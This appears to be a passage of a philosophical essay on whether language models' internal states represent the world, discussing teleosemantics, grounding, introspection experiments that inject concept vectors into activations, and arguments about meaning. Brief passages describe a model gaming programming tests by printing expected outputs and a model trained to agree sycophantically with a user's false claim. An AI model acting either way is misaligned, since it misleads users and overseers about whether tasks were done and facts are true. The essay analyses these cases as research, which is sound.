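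An agent booking a hotel in Lima might read an email, store the note "arrives on the 13th", and later consult the note when it makes the booking. If a software fault changes "13th" to "18th", the agent books the wrong night. The language model's activations match the altered note, so we would find no mistake if we looked only at the model and its immediate input. To find it, we have to consider the whole process, in which the note was supposed to preserve the date from the email.

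The note seems to be a vehicle of content here, since changing it changes the booking, just as changing the model's activations might. It guides the booking even if no person ever reads it, so its role in the agent doesn't depend on a reader as a road sign's does, though one could argue that it has only derived intentionality because it is in English. The model must still connect the note with the booking, an ability it gets from training on human language. No single part therefore seems to carry all the content, since the note contains this guest's date and the model's weights contain what is needed to use a date.

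### States about the model's own states

A model's states might also be about its other states, in which case both the referent and the trigger would be inside the machine. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested this in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He inserted a pattern of activation into a model and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". To obtain a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for similar prompts about other words. If *v* is the resulting vector, the injection changes an activation *h* as follows:

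h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts, but they didn't mention the word. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept and then named it correctly. Otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own repeated writing about bread.

With 50 words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey notes that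 at high strengths the concept took over the model's answers, and the model showed no sign of recognising it as injected.

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced reply, the model became more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards didn't have a similar effect. The answer therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state and not just on the text of the conversation.

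*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected injections but were poor at identifying what had been injected. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The table gives the range of average rates across layers, counting only coherent answers.

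| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. On their account, the models answer correctly when they do because the injected vector makes them more likely to produce the corresponding word.

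They also found reasons to be cautious about the detection. At many layers, the models claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as they claimed to have received one themselves. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. These false claims were less common than reports of injection at the same layers, so some of the detection seems genuine, but a disturbance evidently makes several kinds of strange answer more likely.

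The results may not carry over fully to Claude. Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey suggests that the model may detect anomalies only in certain directions of its activation space. It would then have a limited sensitivity to what was injected, which would fall far short of reading the concept directly. Lindsey also says he hasn't directly shown that the model forms a representation *of* its own state before it answers.

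When the referent is inside the machine, the long chain through other people's writing is gone, but it is still unclear what the detecting state is about. It could represent the injected vector, the fact that the activations are unusual, or an increased tendency to produce a certain word. This is the distance problem on a smaller scale. The report "I detect a thought about bread" is also accurate only if the injected pattern is itself about bread. Neither bread nor the word "bread" triggered the pattern on this occasion. Researchers call it the "bread" pattern because of the prompt they extracted it from, and any connection it has to actual bread goes back to training.

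Training also affects how well models report such states. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant they had become in post-training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learnt to name injected concepts, including some absent from its training examples. In another experiment, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. The model correctly named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't been trained on, with no false alarms. Lindsey's models had never encountered an injection in training, so whatever they used to detect one must have developed for some other purpose. The specially trained models learnt to report injections because correct reports scored better, so we have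 a clearer reason to call their wrong reports mistakes.

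## What training selects a model's states to represent

The models that learnt to report injected concepts can be wrong about them because training rewarded correct reports. Most chatbots have also been trained with rewards. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (circulated in 2023, final version February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such training can give a model states that are about the world, even if the model has processed only text.

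The problem in the title is Harnad's, restated for neural networks. A language model processes vectors only by their numerical values, which raises the question of how a vector could refer to coconuts unless a person interprets it that way. Like Harnad, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about *intrinsic* meaning, which is roughly original intentionality. A 2025 revision of the paper adds that such meaning can still depend on how a system is connected to the world. Their claim covers only internal states and the outputs those states help produce. It leaves open whether language models understand anything or have minds.

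### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different relations. Most of these examples come from the 2023 preprint:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and the system's own perceptions and movements | "Football" and the look of a pitch or the feel of a kick |
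| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of what they have said | One speaker asks the other to rephrase |
| Epistemic | A sentence and a store of information | MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, looks up a medical rule |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept with another representation, such as a visual image of a football pitch, but doesn't explain what makes the image about a pitch. If the image is about a pitch because it resembles one, then the resemblance connects the concept with the world, rather than the link between concept and image. Relational grounding connects words only with other words, as in Harnad's dictionary. Other kinds of grounding assume that the connection with the world already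 exists. Two speakers who check that they mean the same dog must already have thoughts about dogs, and a rule in a medical database must already be about infections.

Harnad's own remedy was sensorimotor grounding. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he replied to the preprint, which he says he only skimmed. He agrees that the problem concerns the connection between words and their referents, but he says a person's word "apple" is connected to apples directly if the person can recognise and handle them. He estimates that about 1,000 words grounded this way would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A text-only model has no such words because it can't recognise or handle anything.

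This correction is fair, because handling an apple involves the apple and not just an image of it. So the disagreement is about what referential grounding requires, not about which kind of grounding matters. But being able to handle apples doesn't by itself explain why a state represents the apple rather than its appearance, so Harnad's proposal also needs a theory of content.

### Information and a history of selection

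Coelho Mollo and Millière take their theory from teleosemantics. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they describe two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world:

- *Information.* The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- *Selection.* Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

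They argue that text can supply the information, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. The selection condition is needed because every state carries far more information than the system uses. A model's state for "Warsaw" might carry information about Poland's capital and about which websites mention the city most often.

Their main argument that language models can meet the selection condition is about post-training:

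1. Some of a model's states carry information about the world, for example about which city is the capital of Poland.
2. Post-training rewards accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.
3. States that carry the right information help the model to give accurate answers, so they persist through this training.
4. These states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information.

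A state with this function can misrepresent. If a fault made the state for Poland's capital produce the answer "Gdańsk", the state would not be doing what training selected it to do.

In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also select the internal states of simple controllers because they guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. Suppose an engineer tries settings for a car's cruise control and keeps those that hold the speed steady. The controller's speed signal might well meet the two conditions. Anyone who accepts that Shea's simple device on a track represents something needn't find this troubling, but it shows how little the conditions require. A model could meet them without having anything like a human belief about Warsaw.

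### Prediction without post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough, most plausibly in domains with strict rules, such as board games. A model that learns only to predict legal moves may develop states that track the board because these states help it predict the next move. The Othello experiments suggest that such states affect the output.

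A computer program generated the lists of moves in those experiments, without a physical board. The program presumably had to keep track of the position to choose legal moves, so the model's states could carry information about that position, which is not part of the text. Whether this counts as representing the world depends on whether a position in a computer's memory is part of the world in the relevant sense.

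The 2025 revision suggests how this could extend to ordinary text, which contains implicit tasks with their own standards of success. For example, if a page of quiz questions has the correct answers underneath, a model has to do something close to answering the questions to predict those answers well. But some quiz pages contain mistakes, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting those too.

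The same theory explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If a text-only model can meet both conditions, it doesn't need them. Even when a model receives images, its training might favour only states about patterns of pixels. For example, a model trained to fill in missing patches of photographs succeeds if its pixels match the missing ones, whether the photograph is real or fake. A robot arm helps only if training selects states because they lead to actions that change the world in the right way, as may happen in the newer vision-language-action models.

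### If Poland moved its capital

An example from Williams shows why the standard of success matters. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear the news for a while, so nearly everyone still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it gives the same answer. That answer is a success if the model's task is to predict the most likely next word, but a failure if its task is to identify the capital.

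Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to identify its task. Pretraining rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true. In post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model. Williams argues that if the people prefer true answers because they are true, the language model can acquire the task of giving true answers.

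But the whole model's task doesn't settle what its parts represent. A pretrained model could still use the real capitals to predict text, as in Williams's case of the writer who is bad at geography. This possibility supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative argument, but it doesn't show that pretrained models work that way.

### Statistics, beliefs or facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current models have trouble meeting the selection condition. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together. It says post-training then shifts these states towards representing human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of the model's answers.

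In Williams's example, the people who judge the answers probably haven't heard about Kraków either, so they would reward "Warsaw". We can separate the three standards by adding a later stage, when everyone has heard the news but most of the text in the training data is older. The table shows whether "Warsaw" would be a success by each standard:

| Situation | Predicting most text | Satisfying human judges | Naming the capital |
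|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital | Success | Success | Success |
| The capital has moved, but few people know | Success | Success | Failure |
| The news has spread, but most text is older | Success | Failure | Failure |

When few people know the answer to a question, human feedback rewards the answer people believe rather than the correct one. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose the judges consider 100 questions and all make the same mistake on five of them. They would approve 95 answers from a model that was always correct, and all 100 from a model that gave the answers they believed. Training would therefore favour states that track the judges' beliefs.

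Now suppose each judge answers a random 5% of questions wrongly. The model can't predict these mistakes, so it does best by always giving the true answer. The objection is therefore strongest for questions on which people share a misconception. On other questions, the same states would track both the facts and what people believe, and we would need a reason to say that they represent one rather than the other.

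One reason to think the model's states represent a judge's beliefs, rather than the facts, is that the beliefs are closer to the reward. The location of the capital affects the judge's approval only by affecting what the judge believes. But this reason isn't decisive. A teacher who rewards a child for saying "bird" also relies on a belief that there is a bird, and we don't conclude that the child's state represents the teacher's belief. The cases differ because the child can see the birds, while a text-only model has access to Warsaw only through other people's words. Still, the example shows that a reward can depend on someone's beliefs without producing a state about those beliefs.

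Even if the objection succeeds, the model's states could still be about something. The statistics of text and people's beliefs are both outside the model, so states that represented them would have content, though not the content we expected. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could also select states for tracking features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept.

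*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least as far as understanding is concerned, without representing it. This is plausible, since someone who knew only what good doctors believe about a disease could give excellent advice about it. But the argument doesn't help show that a model's states are about the disease.

### Borrowed selection

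Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with ruling out the other four kinds of grounding, but argues that teleosemantics is convincing only when selection works as directly as it did for the frog. In the frog's case, the world does the selecting, the frog's own needs determine what counts as success, and success means surviving in that world. A language model's training, by contrast, takes place in text, its connection to the world comes from the human judges, and success means producing suitable language.

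Cojocariu grants that training involves genuine selection and that judges apply standards about the world, such as factual accuracy. But he argues that training does not pass these standards on to the model. A judge compares an answer with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar answers more or less likely.

However, it doesn't seem to be a problem that the signal is only a number. Natural selection gives a lineage of frogs even less detail, because each frog either leaves offspring or doesn't. The important question is what the number depends on, so this part of the argument returns to the role of human beliefs. The point about needs is different, because a language model's survival doesn't depend on getting Poland's capital right. Teleosemantic theories differ on whether this matters. On Shea's account, learning from feedback can be enough, as it was for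 the people who learnt where to touch a screen to gain points. A theory that tied all content to survival would also have to exclude what these people learnt, or explain it through older needs.

Cojocariu also distinguishes *causal ancestry* from *causal coupling*. Removing the fly stops the frog's detector from firing, so the detector is coupled to the fly. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but putting out a fire doesn't change any of the model's states. He illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth, so the settlers gradually change how they use "heavy" and "light". "Outside" comes to mean somewhere deadly. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

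The model can't correct itself while its weights are fixed, but a state can be about something without being coupled to it at the moment. If a hermit believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and the capital moves, he still has the belief, but it is now false. The model's advice about fresh air is like the grid of the robot that someone moved overnight. We could describe the advice as accurate about Earth but used in the wrong place, or as wrong about Mars, and both descriptions treat it as being about a place.

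Cojocariu's comparison with pictures is less convincing. He argues that a photograph of a cat is only a trace and doesn't refer to the cat, and that language models are in an even worse position, like an AI-generated picture made without contact with any cat. Yet he accepts that real fires affected the text and the text affected the weights, so the model has a causal connection to fires, whatever else it lacks. His argument rests on the view that grounding begins with an organism's felt encounters with things, which would exclude a language model even if its training were much more closely connected to facts.

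### When a machine checks the answer

Some post-training has a closer connection to facts because a computer checks the results. A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For a programming task, the computer can run the model's code and reward the model if the code works. Cojocariu discusses only human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post mentions code execution, but as something AI agents do, not as a source of reward. Neither considers whether such checks would answer the objection about human beliefs.

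It is easy to see how they might. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture implying that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Two centuries later, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A human judge in 1960 who trusted Euler might have rejected this equation without checking it. A computer that calculated both sides would get 61,917,364,224 for each and accept the equation. If a model were rewarded based on such a check, training would favour states that helped it find true equations, including ones nobody believed.

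People still choose what to check, and sometimes the test depends on their beliefs. A programmer who wrongly thinks that every fourth year is a leap year might write a test that expects 2100 to be one, and that test would reject a correct program. Checking a final answer against a list of solutions has the same weakness, because people wrote the list. People's choice of what to check is less of a problem when the computer supplies the answer. If a model is rewarded for making programs run faster, people choose speed as the goal, but the time each program takes depends on the machine and not on anyone's beliefs.

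Rewarding speed also avoids a problem that arises with mathematics. Numbers can't cause anything, so it isn't clear how a model's state could carry causal information about them, even if a checker accepts only valid proofs. But a slow operation makes a program take longer, which lowers the reward. Suppose a model develops a state that distinguishes slow operations from fast ones, and training strengthens that state because it leads to faster programs. This state seems to meet both conditions, and the reward depends on the machine's behaviour without anyone judging the particular program. The model may first have learnt about slow operations from what people wrote, but the machine's behaviour now explains why the model keeps the state.

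This answers the objection about beliefs for a narrow class of states, but it doesn't settle exactly what those states represent. If a model learns to recognise the examples in a test and prints the expected results without solving the problem, training has rewarded passing the test instead of writing a correct program. We could say that the states track the contents of the test, much as we could say that the frog's signal represents a retinal image. More varied tests would make this trick harder, but they wouldn't show that every state that helps a model pass represents what the programmer had in mind.

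States about programs also do not become states about Poland. A computer can check the answer "Warsaw" against an official record, but people keep that record. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature would be easier to check, because a thermometer can measure the result. Training with such checks could extend selection by facts well beyond mathematics and programming, but only to questions that an instrument can settle.

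### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, concerns what gives the states of AI systems their meaning. It proposes to explain that meaning by the purposes of designers, deployers and users instead of the history of training. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then that is its *deployment function*, even if it was trained only to predict text. The answer "Warsaw" would then be a mistake as soon as the capital moved, whatever the judges believed.

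According to the abstract, a model's internal states can have functions even though nobody designed the states and engineers often don't know what they do. Its example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive the sea but knew nothing about the plates. On this account, the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because the plates contributed to what the Romans wanted. Similarly, a state inside a model has the function of carrying information about capitals if this contributes to what people use the model for.

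Such functions allow for misrepresentation, since a state that fails to make its contribution is malfunctioning. The abstract also argues that they suit researchers who inspect models. These researchers usually want to know why a model fails at its current job, which may differ from what its training encouraged. This is a good argument about which description is most useful. The approach also handles Søgaard's identical models well, because two copies used for the same purpose would have the same content even if only one had been through a feedback stage.

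On this account, a model's state has a function only because people have a purpose for the whole system, so the model has only derived intentionality. Suppose a geography teacher uses a model to answer questions about capitals, while a linguist uses an identical copy to study what people tend to write. The same state could represent Poland's capital in one copy and a pattern of usage in the other. This dependence on people's purposes is also why Shea left design out of his account of original content. The state's content is still more independent than that of a word on a road sign in one respect, because nobody has to interpret the state or know that it exists, and researchers can be wrong about what it contributes.

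Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also gives designers a central role, but asks what a language model represents as a whole, as a scientific model does. On this view, it represents a class of appropriate linguistic outputs that its makers have constructed, and doesn't directly represent the world. This fits the fact that developers choose which answers to reward. The view doesn't rule out that a particular state inside the model tracks capitals, because what the whole model represents doesn't determine what each of its states represents.

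Training and deployment can also give the same state different functions. Suppose human judges consistently preferred answers that agreed with the user during training, and a company then sells the model as a reference work. When a user wrongly suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a state that tracks the user's opinion makes the model agree. The state has done what training selected it to do, but the model has failed at the company's purpose. An engineer repairing the model has good reason to judge it by that purpose. But the company's purpose can't change the state's original content, which, if it has any, is about the user's opinion.

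## Views that require something else: consciousness, interpreters or communicative intentions

Some philosophers would deny that a state is about anything even if training selected it for tracking the user's opinion and it met every condition teleosemantics imposes. Woodward argues that causal relations on their own are "simply not capable of bestowing intentionality" on the things they connect. Others think brains have no deeper kind of content than machines do, or that a model's output has meaning only if someone has the right intentions or follows the right norms.

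### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to see red. *Phenomenal intentionality* is the aboutness that a state has solely because of what it is like to be in it. If you seem to see a red cube and there isn't one in front of you, your experience is inaccurate without anyone having to interpret it. In 1998 Charles Siewert argued from cases like this that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate purely because of how they feel.

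Terence Horgan and John Tienson made a broader case in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs it with two creatures that have exactly the same experiences throughout their existence:

1. Nobody can separate the content of an experience, such as seeing a red pen on a table, from how it feels. The two therefore share many perceptual contents.
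2. Accepting that things are as they look also has a feel, so they share their perceptual beliefs.
3. Even wondering whether to cook meatloaf has a feel of its own. Such feelings, together with the perceptual beliefs, fix many of their other beliefs.
4. So the two share much of what they think, whatever their surroundings are like.

One of them could even be a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying the signals a body would normally send. Many people find it natural to say this brain could believe it was lying on a beach, although it has never had contact with one.

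This argument establishes at most that *some* intentionality comes from consciousness. A negative verdict on AI needs the stronger claim that all of it does. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, distinguishes four versions of that claim:

- All intentionality is phenomenal (Galen Strawson).
- Other intentional states exist, but they derive their content from phenomenal ones (Colin McGinn and Kriegel himself).
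- A state has underived intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious (Searle).
- A state needs only suitable connections to conscious states, for example as part of the same web of inferences (Horgan and Tienson).

On all four versions, a system that could never have experiences has no original intentionality.

The most common argument for these claims is that nothing except consciousness could make content determinate. Whenever a rabbit causes one of your thoughts, so does a collection of undetached rabbit parts, yet you seem to be thinking about rabbits. Saul Kripke's arithmetical example is "quus", which works like "plus" when both numbers are below 57 but otherwise gives the answer 5. Someone who has never added larger numbers has behaved exactly as if they meant quus by "plus". The way a thought feels might rule out these alternatives if causes and behaviour cannot.

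Searle's version concerns what he called *aspectual shape*, the way a state presents its object, as when someone thinks of Venus as Hesperus and not as Phosphorus. He argued that no physical or functional facts about an unconscious state could fix its aspectual shape. On his view, a sleeper's belief that Lima is in Peru therefore has content only because it is a disposition to produce conscious thoughts. He thought the robot with a camera and arms lacked this connection to consciousness.

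Martin Davies replied that Searle might be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive science also studies kinds that don't depend on consciousness. The argument from determinacy assumes that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts, which is controversial. And if all the physical facts together don't determine content but consciousness does, then consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts, a conclusion that anyone who expects a physical explanation of the mind has reason to resist.

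Feelings also don't seem to fix reference. Someone looking at Judy and someone looking at her identical twin Trudy could have the same experience, yet they see different people. Brian Loar, an early defender of phenomenal intentionality, accepted that reference depends on relations to the outside world, but he thought that what a person's experience is like determines which of those relations matter. Other defenders, including Katalin Farkas and David Pitt, deny that reference depends on such relations, but it seems hard to explain the twin case otherwise. If Loar is right, consciousness would add to the causal ties, not replace them.

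Kriegel describes another difference that experience might make. Tree rings can represent a tree's age *to* a botanist but not to the tree, whereas a conscious state represents something to the person who has it. By analogy, a model's map of cities might represent Peru to a researcher with a probe but not to the model. One could answer that the map represents Peru to the later layers that use it, much as the frog's signal guides its prey-catching mechanism. Kriegel doubts that this is the same as representing something to a subject. He seems right, but it isn't obvious that aboutness requires a subject.

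What phenomenal intentionality implies for AI therefore depends on whether AI systems are conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consciousness might consist in tracking things or in a functional role. If so, a machine with the right causal organisation would be conscious, and its states could have original intentionality.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We could predict a chess computer's moves by taking the *physical stance* and calculating what happens in its circuits, or by taking the *design stance* and working from what its program is supposed to do. It is usually easier to take the *intentional stance*, in which we treat the computer as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its position and purpose, and predict that it will make a move that serves its goals.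 According to Dennett, a system that this strategy predicts well enough is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* has beliefs. For a thermostat, we learn nothing from the strategy that we couldn't learn more easily from the design.

Dennett denied that people have a deeper kind of intentionality than machines do. In his example, someone moves a vending machine that accepts American quarters to Panama, where its new owners choose it because it also accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The state that used to signal a quarter now signals the Panamanian coin, only because the machine's function has changed. Dennett thought that human mental states get their content in a similar way, except that their functions come from natural selection rather than from an owner's choice.

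On this view, a language model has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer works. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious obstacle may be instability, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess while another has no interest in it. The other is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The second reply risks explaining too much, since almost any answer might please someone. It would help only if we could specify in advance what would please a particular user and predict the model's answer from that.

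People also attribute minds very readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, fear and escape. They warn that fluent text can similarly give the impression of a mind without providing enough evidence for one. Dennett's test is more demanding because attributions must produce successful predictions.

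Ned Block imagined a machine that passes such a test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would seem to have beliefs, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own. One answer is that nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible openings of just 20 tokens is:

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Even if only one in a billion made sense, there would be about 10⁸⁵, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that converses well must therefore work out many of its replies, so conversing well is some evidence of how it is organised internally. But this answer treats internal organisation as important, and Dennett's definition doesn't mention it. We also use the intentional stance to attribute beliefs to a whole system, so it doesn't directly show what a particular activation represents.

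### Content as a gloss, and minds without content

Frances Egan's deflationary account does address particular internal states. On her account, a computational theory of vision specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, for example one that takes the brightness at each point of an image and finds where it changes sharply. The mechanism would compute the same function in any surroundings. When scientists add that its output represents the edges of objects, they are supplying a *gloss* that connects the computation to the ability they want to explain, seeing objects.

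If this is right, the dispute about the frog doesn't need a single answer. A biologist studying how frogs feed can say that the signal represents food, while one studying the retina can say that it represents something small, dark and moving. Similarly, Othello-GPT's activations are real, and "mine" and "yours" are a gloss that helps researchers explain its moves. The model doesn't lack any kind of content that a brain has, because neither has content independently of our explanations.

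Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, points out that this leaves open what makes a physical system eligible for such a gloss. Part of the answer is presumably that the gloss must fit what the system does. Using the labels "mine" and "yours", researchers found simple edits that changed the model's moves as predicted, and those edits would have worked under any labels. A defender of exploited correspondence could say that content consists in facts like these. A gloss is also a thought about something, so we need to explain what gives the scientist's own thoughts their content. Limiting the account to the states that cognitive science posits avoids a regress but doesn't answer that question.

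The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds, which include the abilities to perceive and act that animals and infants have without language, have no content. They accept that tree rings correlate with a tree's age, but they think content must be capable of being true or false, and a correlation is neither. They also accept that natural selection gave frogs a response aimed at flies, but they don't think having a target gives the response content. They argue that content comes only with shared practices of using symbols, in which people hold one another to standards of correctness.

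On this view, a model's activations don't have content just because they correlate with cities and training selected them for doing so. A model might still acquire content by taking part in human linguistic practices, but someone would have to show that producing text for people counts as taking part.

Shea's device on a track is a difficult case for Hutto and Myin. When its register reads 2 metres too high, the device stops 2 metres short of the charging point. The device misses its target, but we can also say how wrong the register is and use that to predict where the device will stop. Hutto and Myin could call this a mismatch between two physical quantities. The disagreement would then be largely about whether a mismatch that explains a failure should be called misrepresentation.

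### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are concerned with the text that models print. Their argument is short:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whoever or whatever produces it has certain communicative intentions and beliefs about what words mean.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
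3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

They defend the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge what she said to be false, so the meaning of "bat" seems to depend on what she had in mind.

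Similarly, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" leaves it open who was wearing the glasses and whose they were. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the problem affects every word, because any string of marks could have countless meanings in possible languages. For example, a "boot" is footwear in Canadian English but may be part of a car in British English, so what someone means by the word depends partly on which conventions they are using.

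They don't require speakers to think about any of this, because the intentions and beliefs can be implicit. A speaker's implicit beliefs about meaning consist in having concepts that correspond to the words she understands. Her implicit intention to say something consists in the fact that the corresponding thought explains what she says.

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that tokens often divide words at points unrelated to meaning, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the piece of equipment. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors shows which kind of data they encode. Training also rewards a model for predicting tokens, so they think its implicit beliefs, if it has any, are about tokens.

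They explain the apparent meaning of a model's output as *ersatz* meaning. In their view, the output means nothing, like the ants' trail that happened to spell out a sentence about Peano, but we can read it as if a competent speaker had written it. This pretence can be useful. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and its answer mentions bats, you will learn something by taking the word "bats" to refer to the animals.

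The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. In later layers, the activation for "bat" after "cricket" can differ from the one after "nocturnal". If replacing the "nocturnal" activation with the "cricket" one made the model write about wickets instead of wings, the model's internal state would explain which kind of bat its text described. That would look much like an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, so whether models have such intentions is partly an empirical question. The point about proteins would seem to count against brains too, because nothing in a single nerve impulse indicates whether it came from an eye or an ear.

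Those who think a word's history fixes its reference might reject the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's point that borrowing a name's reference requires an intention to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. There must be some difference between continuing an old use and starting a new one, but it might lie in how a system goes on to use the name rather than in an intention. A model can go on to write about battles in one conversation and, if the user has introduced the aardvark, about termites in another.

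Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald proposed in 2024 that models' outputs can have derived meaning, somewhat as photocopies do. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the copier preserves what she wrote. A model composes new text, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that it preserves intelligibility because it is causally sensitive to whether people could understand the text.

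Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. They conclude that models are sensitive only to those patterns. But any distant cause will seem irrelevant if we hold fixed everything through which it acts. Their reasoning would also imply that our vision isn't sensitive to dogs, because it would have developed in the same way if something else had always produced the same images on the retina.

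Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, this wouldn't show that the model has no thoughts. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. Whether the sentences mean anything when this person says them is a separate question from whether the person has beliefs.

### Norms for using a model

According to Ruyant, norms of use determine what a model represents, and its makers or an established practice can set those norms. A tourist who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and doesn't make it represent Brussels. In Ruyant's view, people also misuse a language model if they take its output to represent the world directly. When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output represents an English word, not a kind of astronomical object.

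Ruyant holds that most outputs are made-up examples of the appropriate texts that the model represents. A user who converses with a chatbot is therefore taking part in a fiction that depends largely on the user's own imagination. A text can stop being mere fiction when a person adopts it as their own, for example by signing and sending a letter that a model drafted.

One of Ruyant's reasons is that tokens are often pieces of words, and a piece of the word "planet" doesn't stand for a piece of a planet. But the letters in a human sentence don't stand for pieces of things either, and they can still form words about planets. The appeal to norms also seems to allow what a model represents to change. Many people use chatbots to find out facts, and companies encourage them to. If an established practice can determine what a model represents, this one might eventually make chatbots' answers represent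 the world, though only in the derived way that a map does.

### From content to minds and moral status

Even if some of a model's states have original content, it doesn't follow that the model has a mind, understands anything or is conscious. On Shea's account, the register in a device on a track has content, but hardly anyone would say that the device is conscious or understands where it is.

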